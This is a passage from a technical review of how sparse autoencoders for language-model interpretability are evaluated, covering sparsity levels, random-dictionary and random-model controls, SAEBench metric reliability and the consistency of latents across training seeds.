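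In another experiment, five concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of the variance within a concept only if k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. With k = 8, it could do so only for the simplest concept. A single k can therefore be too low for one concept and higher than necessary for another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that something similar happened in Gemma at an L0 of 750, where some BatchTopK latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

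### Why other results favor sparser codes

Two earlier results seem to conflict with an L0 of about 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and sparser SAEs had more concept neurons in Zaigrajew and colleagues' CLIP study.

The model and layer cannot explain the first difference, because both groups studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Width is not a good explanation either. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 synthetic features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Narrower SAEs should therefore need a lower L0. The main SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues were twice as wide as those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so they should need a higher L0, not a lower one.

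The disagreement more likely comes from the choice of tests. The range of 50 to 150 is a compromise between tests that favor very different values. Even the probing tests differ: Karvonen and colleagues concentrated on a single latent per concept, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16 for layer 12. A denser code that spreads a concept over several latents would do better with 16 latents than with one. The disagreement is also fairly small, because 150 is not far from 200 and neither study found a sharp optimum.

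There is no reason to expect CLIP and Gemma SAEs to need the same number of active features, since the CLIP SAEs encode one 768-dimensional vector for a whole image and the Gemma SAEs encode a 2,304-dimensional vector for each token. Most of the CLIP SAEs with few concept neurons had more than 1,000 active latents, so overly dense codes could explain their low counts. Of the two TopK SAEs, the one trained with k = 64 had more concept neurons than the one trained with k = 256. Density is a less obvious explanation for that difference, although the right L0 for CLIP may be below 256.

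The count of concept neurons can also hide the mixing that a low L0 causes, because a mixed latent can pass even the strictest filters if one concept dominates. The k = 64 SAE could therefore have the most concept neurons even if many of them are mixed. Measuring decoder similarity in CLIP SAEs trained with a range of k would help test this, without labels or a vocabulary.

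## Whether random dictionaries score as well as learned ones

Researchers can test a metric by scoring a control, which is an SAE trained in a way that prevents it from properly learning a model's features. If the control scores as well as an ordinary SAE, a high score on that metric is not good evidence that an SAE has learned those features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls:

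- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random decoder direction, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent keeps random encoder weights, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The controls and ordinary SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. With an expansion factor of 32, the SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. L0 ranged from 80 to 320. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing is the RAVEL test of changing one fact about an entity.

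| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary makes the controls look closer to ordinary SAEs than its fuller results do. It reports 0.79 for the controls against 0.85 for ordinary SAEs on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on description scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The control scores do not all come from the same control. The 0.69 matches the frozen decoder, while the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.66. When probing used five latents, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.126 below the ordinary one.

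### Reconstruction separates the controls better than one-latent probing

At an L0 of 225, the frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.70 on one-latent probing, the same as the ordinary SAE. Its reconstructions were much worse. At an L0 of 160, JumpReLU, the better of the two frozen-decoder designs, explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between ordinary SAEs and controls. Explained variance differed significantly in all 30, one-latent probing in 21 and causal editing in 20.

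Each comparison used only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that random and learned dictionaries score equally well. For the frozen decoder in the table, the probing gap is 0.029, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.08. The gap also depends on the layer. On layer 19 of Gemma, the ordinary SAE scored 0.81 and the frozen decoder scored 0.73.

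This comparison also unfairly favours reconstruction as a metric. Training optimises reconstruction, and freezing weights restricts training, so a control should almost always reconstruct worse than an ordinary SAE, even if the ordinary SAE used its extra freedom to learn mixed latents. The result shows that explained variance can detect a badly restricted SAE, but not that the SAE with higher explained variance has the truer concepts. The synthetic tests gave clear cases where it did not.

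Causal editing is of little use for comparing SAEs outside layer 12. On the other two layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, even a JumpReLU control on Llama that explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing tasks. That control scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. Half of the score rewards leaving other facts intact, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. By these later layers, the model may already have copied the facts about a city to other tokens, where editing the city's own token cannot affect them. On layer 12, where editing did work, the frozen decoder scored far below the learned one.

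### What each control can still learn

The frozen decoder control has a trained encoder. Probing and description scores depend only on the encoder, so this control is not a random dictionary for these tests.

In an audit of SAEBench that cites the frozen controls, Chanin took a public SAE with 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma and shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. Each latent then fired exactly as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The five-latent probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the description score stayed at 0.790, but the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

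The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for probing and descriptions, and it did worse than the ordinary SAE on both. Its one-latent probing score was 0.083 lower. Only about 30 percent of its latents had description scores above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE's scores averaged 0.90.

Chanin also tested a stricter control, with random weights in both the encoder and the decoder and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original. It scored below the original on all six of the metrics in the audit, including these four:

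| Metric | Original SAE | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Five-latent probing | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 |

The random SAE still scored 0.744 on probing. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the original's improvement over guessing. A researcher who saw only its score might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

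The random SAE's description score of 0.694 is no better than a scorer could get without a description. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the SAEBench test uses ten random passages and four that activate the latent, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right on about 10 of 14 passages, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so their scores are not comparable with these.

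### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the ordinary SAE on reconstruction and causal editing, but it is also the least random of the three controls. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The limit allows the decoder direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

Training can adjust u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any concept's direction is nearly perpendicular to r, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whichever concept it learns, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. In the CLIP study, the strictest similarity threshold for a concept neuron was only 0.42.

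Korznikov and colleagues defend the control by calculating the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. That chance is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so the latents almost certainly cannot point exactly at the feature. But the calculation does not rule out a similarity of 0.6 between a latent and the feature, which could be enough for good scores.

They also tried stricter limits. For each limit τ, the next table adds √(1 − τ²), the largest similarity allowed with a direction perpendicular to the start. All the SAEs started from uniformly random directions.

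| Limit τ | Largest similarity allowed | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores changed little between 0.80 and 0.95. The last step is more revealing. Going from 0.95 to a completely frozen decoder lowered explained variance by 0.26 and causal editing by 0.12, more than all the earlier steps together. Even a small learned part of each direction therefore does much of the work. (The frozen decoder in the first table reached 0.570 because its random directions had the same covariance as real activations.)

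Some evidence supports the view that SAEs can reconstruct well without moving far from a random start. After 5 percent of training, most decoder directions in one ordinary JumpReLU SAE were still close to where they began, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training. This is a good reason not to treat reconstruction as proof that an SAE has learned concepts. However, the result does not show that the directions are still random, since a small movement towards a concept can matter a great deal.

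### Why random directions can match concepts

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can raise probing scores by itself, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. The probe then uses labels to pick the best one. The chosen latent is tested on different texts, so its score does not come only from fitting noise in the labels. A random direction that happens to point slightly towards a concept can carry some real information about it.

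A simplified calculation shows how the number of latents matters. Suppose two classes of text differ along one direction, the activations vary equally in all directions, and a probe along the right direction is 95 percent accurate. A probe along a direction with cosine similarity c to the right one then has an accuracy of

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(1.645\,c)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best has a similarity of about 0.09, which gives an accuracy of only 56 percent. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the best similarity would be about 0.3 and the accuracy 69 percent, compared with 54 percent for a typical single direction.

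Chance matches probably explain part of the random SAEs' scores, but the results are not evidence that a larger dictionary helps much. Karvonen and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.65 on the same layer by choosing among the 2,304 coordinates of the activation itself. The frozen encoder had 32 times as many directions and scored 0.638. Its limit on active latents may have cancelled any benefit from the extra directions, because a latent that rarely fires gives a probe little to use.

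The gap between ordinary and random SAEs may also be small because standard encoders leave a lot of room for improvement. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced the inner product that a BatchTopK encoder normally uses to score its inputs with a score based on cosine similarity. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the one-latent probing score from 0.667 to about 0.81, although reconstruction was tied and description scores were about the same.

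Chance matches affect a count of concept neurons much less, because the count requires a high similarity instead of a weak correlation. In CLIP's 768 dimensions, the similarity threshold of 0.42 is more than 11 standard deviations above the mean similarity for a uniformly random direction. A random decoder would therefore have practically no concept neurons, even with 6,144 latents and 20,000 words. But the count ignores the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen encoder could still score well.

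Random directions can also look meaningful because they fire too often. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, compared SAE latents with individual neurons and random directions. It tested each one on passages written to match its name and on passages written for a different name. On the mismatched passages, neurons and random directions scored 36 to 66 percent because they were active on almost any text, while SAE latents scored 2 to 4 percent. Testing names on mismatched passages is therefore a useful check.

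### SAEs trained on random models

Another kind of control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, description scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained version. Reconstruction scores were often similar. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage on description scores.

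They also replaced each word's input vector in the trained model with new random noise every time the word appeared. Description scores then fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a randomised model still has some structure.

To see why, suppose an input x is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is the sparse code. A random layer with weights W turns it into

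$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random nonlinear network did not destroy the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

Latents from a randomised model can have correct descriptions. The model still gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent for "river", which a language model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents represented more abstract concepts, whereas in the randomised models, latents tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. High description scores are therefore evidence that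 latents are understandable, but not that the model learned the concepts they represent.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SAEBench on Pythia-1B, and the trained model scored significantly higher on most metrics, with the exception of targeted probe perturbation. They warn that comparing the two models on this test may be misleading, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

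The two studies are compatible. Most of the SAEBench tests involve concepts such as professions, which a random model represents poorly, so even an ideal SAE trained on a random model would score badly. SAEs on the trained model score higher partly because of the model itself. A control with a random encoder or decoder is more informative than either comparison for choosing between two SAEs on the same trained model.

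### Checking whether latents recur

Random models and random dictionaries do fail one other kind of test, which measures whether a second SAE with a different seed finds the same latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a trained and a randomly initialised GPT-2. Latents from both models could get high description scores, but those from the random model did not recur across seeds.

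Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching latents have matching effects. Li removed a latent from an image model's activations, separately removed its closest counterpart in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between ordinary SAEs, 12 to 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

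The zero result for random directions is almost inevitable. At the layer where the removal happens, two latents can pass only if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least √0.75, or about 0.87. The closest match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.14. The results for ordinary SAEs are more informative, because 30 percent of the matched pairs failed even in the best setting.

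## Which metrics track known features and separate similar SAEs

Random dictionaries can expose a metric that gives a broken SAE a good score, but researchers more often compare two properly trained SAEs that differ in one detail, such as the sparsity penalty. A metric for that comparison must track feature quality and be precise enough to detect small differences. Chanin tested six SAEBench evaluations for both properties in the same audit that included the SAE with a shuffled decoder.

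### A synthetic model with known features

The audit takes its ground truth from *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each activation, it selects a set of features, scales each one's direction by a strength, and adds the results. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

The features depend on each other, as they probably do in real models. The generator draws one number per feature from a normal distribution in which these numbers are correlated. Feature i, which should occur with probability $p_i$, is present when its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. 10,880 of the features also form 128 trees, each with a general feature at the top and three levels of more specific ones below. A specific feature can occur only when its parent does, and two features with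 the same parent never occur together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores compare them with the truth. The first, direction recovery, pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(j,i)} \left|\cos(d_j, f_i)\right|$$

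Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent j, $f_i$ is the direction of feature i, and L and N are the numbers of latents and features. Suppose one latent has similarities of 0.8 with feature A and 0.6 with feature B, while another has 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing the first latent with A and the second with B gives an average of 0.45. Swapping them gives 0.65, so the score uses the second pairing. Random latents would score about 0.15, because each would lie fairly close to one of the many features by chance.

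The second score, firing accuracy, is the F1 score for how well each latent's firing predicts the presence of the one feature matched to it.

### Reconstruction and the truth scores

*SynthSAEBench* compares five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, did best on both truth scores despite poor reconstruction. Their firing accuracy peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. Probes therefore beat SAE latents even when every feature is linear, so nonlinear features cannot fully explain the gap in language models.

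Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both truth scores. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before looking for the one that best fits what remains. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more while its truth scores fell. It seems to reduce error by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Anyone choosing by explained variance would have preferred it to Matryoshka.

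Korznikov and colleagues instead found that Matryoshka had the worst recovery in their test on data from the same benchmark. They averaged over all features, whereas the recovery score here covers only as many features as the SAE has latents. *SynthSAEBench* also gave its Matryoshka SAEs a special auxiliary loss that revived dead latents and improved recovery, especially at low L0. Either difference could explain the conflict, so Matryoshka's lead may depend on how well researchers train it.

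Chanin used 35 SAEs, the same five designs at seven levels of L0. The audit's summary table lists reconstruction's correlation with the truth as "high" but gives no number. A positive correlation within each design would be unsurprising, since a higher L0 usually improves reconstruction, and direction recovery also tended to rise or level off as L0 increased. But Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka show that the relationship can reverse between designs. A single correlation across all 35 SAEs would mix these two patterns, and a researcher choosing between designs needs to know about the reversal.

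### How well probing, SCR and TPP track recovery

For the other metrics, Chanin built synthetic versions of the SAEBench tests. Some probing tasks test for a single feature, while others test for a combination of two or three. The combinations imitate human concepts that do not correspond to one feature. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l". Chanin assumes that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. "Mixed" concepts combine these with rarer features that the SAEs have probably not learned.

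The table gives Spearman correlations with direction recovery across the 35 SAEs. The numbers in brackets are how many latents each probe uses, or how many SCR and TPP remove.

| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, mixed concepts (1, 4, 16) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Probing, single common features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP, common features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
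| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked recovery best. As a check, Chanin also tried single features that the SAEs had probably not learned, and the correlation was only +0.01 to +0.23. The lower figure for 16 latents on single common features arose because almost every trained SAE was over 99 percent accurate on these tasks, although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy varied too little to show which SAEs were better.

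Probing was less closely related to firing accuracy, with correlations of +0.45 to +0.52 on mixed concepts. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so weak firing when the feature is absent doesn't lower the probing score. Firing accuracy and direction recovery can rank SAEs differently for the same reason. In most designs, firing accuracy fell as L0 rose, but direction recovery did not.

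SCR and TPP normally remove 10 latents. At that setting, TPP had almost no relationship with direction recovery and a correlation of −0.69 with firing accuracy. SCR had a correlation of +0.65, but an ideal SAE, with exactly the right directions and activations, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse on SCR. This might be because a good SAE concentrates the unwanted concept in a few latents, so removing hundreds more mostly destroys other information.

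SCR also depends on details unrelated to the SAE. Across all 39 SAEs, including the ideal one and three damaged controls, training the probe on batches of 64 examples instead of 16 lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54. On altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin treats that range as a serious failure, but each version had only five trained SAEs, too few for a reliable rank correlation.

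Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. That weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' study, since these were two of the tests on which those SAEs did best. Their high truth scores in *SynthSAEBench* partly make up for this.

The synthetic data cannot be used to test description scores or causal editing, which need real text and a real language model. No one knows whether the data have a realistic number of features or realistic correlations between them. The reassuring result from the check on features outside the SAE's range also depends on how often and how strongly features fire. In some of the altered versions, probing scores for those features tracked recovery too, at +0.67 to +0.73.

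### Noise in repeated tests

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed of the test. If one run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With only five runs to estimate s, a difference between two SAEs is reliable at the 95 percent level if it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

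Averaging three runs for each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s. (The paper prints 1.6s, which does not follow from its formula.)

A second experiment measured how clearly each metric separates SAEs. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka architectures at k = 50 and k = 100, and scored them at 28 points during training. Each metric's signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the four SAEs' average scores divided by the random variation from one point to the next. At a ratio of 1, the differences between SAEs are no larger than this variation.

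| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | – | – | 14.2 |
| One-latent probing, 113 tasks | 0.763 | 0.004 | 5.4–6.6 |
| One-latent probing, original version | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | 1.1–1.6 |

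(Ranges in the last column cover several settings of the same test.)

The smallest difference that TPP can reliably detect is larger than the TPP score itself. Probing became much more precise with the larger set of tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, where the probe's regularisation strength is also set by cross-validation. Causal editing gave nearly the same score on every repeat but still separated the four SAEs less clearly than probing did. A metric with little noise can still separate SAEs poorly if their scores are close together.

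The value for MSE, 14.2, was much higher than for any other type of metric. Part of that gap is trivial, because two of the SAEs had twice as many active latents as the other two, which lowers reconstruction error whatever the latents represent.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also expects a good metric to rise as an SAE trains. Probing, description and causal editing scores rose for all four SAEs. TPP rose during training when it removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell in every SAE when it removed 50 or more. Even at its standard setting, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens.

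A score can fall because the SAE is worse, even if the metric is sound. When L0 is too low, training pushes latents to mix features, and a good metric should then give a lower score. That is unlikely to explain the drop here, because the other tests improved in the same runs, and SCR and TPP also tracked known features poorly.

### Choosing between similar SAEs

The four SAEs so far differ a great deal. Chanin set a harder test with Matryoshka SAEs that all had k = 100 and differed only in how many nested sizes, from one to four, each training step used. Each version had three training seeds, which let Chanin divide the variation in every score into parts due to the version, the seed and changes during training.

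The version accounted for 39 percent of the variation in MSE, 27 percent in one-latent probing on the 113 tasks and 25 percent in causal editing. In the original one-latent probing test, it accounted for 5 percent of the variation and the training seed for 71 percent. The version accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a level that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are alive.

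Ranking the four versions by MSE gave the same order for every seed, with the single-size version first. Probing with five latents on the 113 tasks also gave the same winner every time, but it was the version with two sizes. We would expect the MSE order from the training objective, because extra nested sizes mean the SAE is trained for other goals besides its full reconstruction.

Repeating a test shows how precise it is, but not whether it measures something that matters. L0 is an extreme example because it hardly varies between repeats and perfectly separates an SAE with k = 50 from one with k = 100, yet it doesn't show which has better latents. The synthetic benchmark is useful because it can show when a precise metric doesn't track the quality of the latents, as it did for Matching Pursuit's excellent reconstruction.

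Chanin also compared how the metrics rank the SAEs in each set of four. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 for the very different SAEs but only +0.08 for the similar ones, so an SAE's rank on one metric barely predicted its rank on another. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the original-style probes had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs per set, each correlation is a rough estimate, and the averages include several settings of the same tests. But the drop is consistent with the finding that seeds and training noise outweigh small differences between SAEs on most metrics.

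If a researcher tries a small change to an SAE and runs SAEBench once, one version may therefore score higher just by chance. Training several seeds of each version would help, but would take much more compute.

### Consistency across training seeds

Training several seeds also allows a test that needs neither labels nor known features. If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them too. *Position* argues that researchers should routinely report this consistency. It scores consistency with the formula for direction recovery, replacing the true features with the second SAE's decoder directions.

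Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30 percent. Even across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

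*Position* reports a more favorable result for TopK SAEs on the same language model, a consistency of 0.80. Both results can be right, because an average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with many latents failing a strict threshold, particularly one that also applies to the encoder. The SAEs in *Position* were also half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as width increases. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average similarity and two versions of the threshold count, which makes such comparisons easier.

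The studies disagree about which designs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK, even at similar sparsity, whereas TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent designs in *Position*. *Position* used the settings that made each design most consistent, which may have changed the ranking.

### Whether consistent latents are true features

In theory, SAEs that learn the same features as each other can also have learned the model's true features. *Position* relies on a theorem about dictionaries in which no two different codes with k active latents produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries exactly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, using k active latents per example, their latents must be the same except for order and scale. If the model's true features form such a dictionary, the SAEs have found them. But SAEs for language models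 do not reconstruct exactly, and the theorem uses a very large set of examples, 940,800 (3 × 560²) for only 16 latents with three active.

*Position* also tested the idea on synthetic data, using TopK SAEs with the correct k.

| True features | Latents | Direction recovery | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the SAEs found nearly all the features but were not very consistent across runs. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match one feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. Low consistency can therefore mean that an SAE is too wide rather than that its latents are wrong.

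In all three rows, consistency was no higher than recovery, and *Position* suggests using consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery. The bound could fail if every run made the same mistake, and feature absorption is a likely example. If every seed learned one latent for a general feature and another for the sum of that feature and a specific one, consistency would be 1. But if the two features were perpendicular, recovery would be only (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85.

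Consistency can also come from the training setup. SAEs with the same starting weights and data would agree perfectly whatever their latents represented. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed helped another study match latents between layers.

Requiring latents to recur would also discard some that look useful. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description score was 0.865, but its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. This latent is an exception, since latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average. Rare concepts are especially likely to be discarded. In *Position*, the rarest latents in the Pythia SAEs had an average similarity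 of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

Some latents that don't recur across training runs may still reflect real structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. For example, two sets of four perpendicular axes can span the same four-dimensional space even if every axis in one set has an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.5 with every axis in the other, so that no pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. In the paper's synthetic test, SAEs likewise recovered the space that a group of true features occupied without finding the individual features. A metric that compares single latents would not detect this recovery, but the recovery also would not help someone who wants to read one concept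 from each latent.

Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because stable latents fire more often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or broader categories of meaning.

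Reconstruction can converge before latents become this stable. For SAEs trained with little compute, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that similarity between seeds was within 1.5 percent of the level for random dictionaries. Once SAEs are well trained, however, good reconstruction and stable latents need not conflict. In the GPT-2 experiment, researchers built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench.
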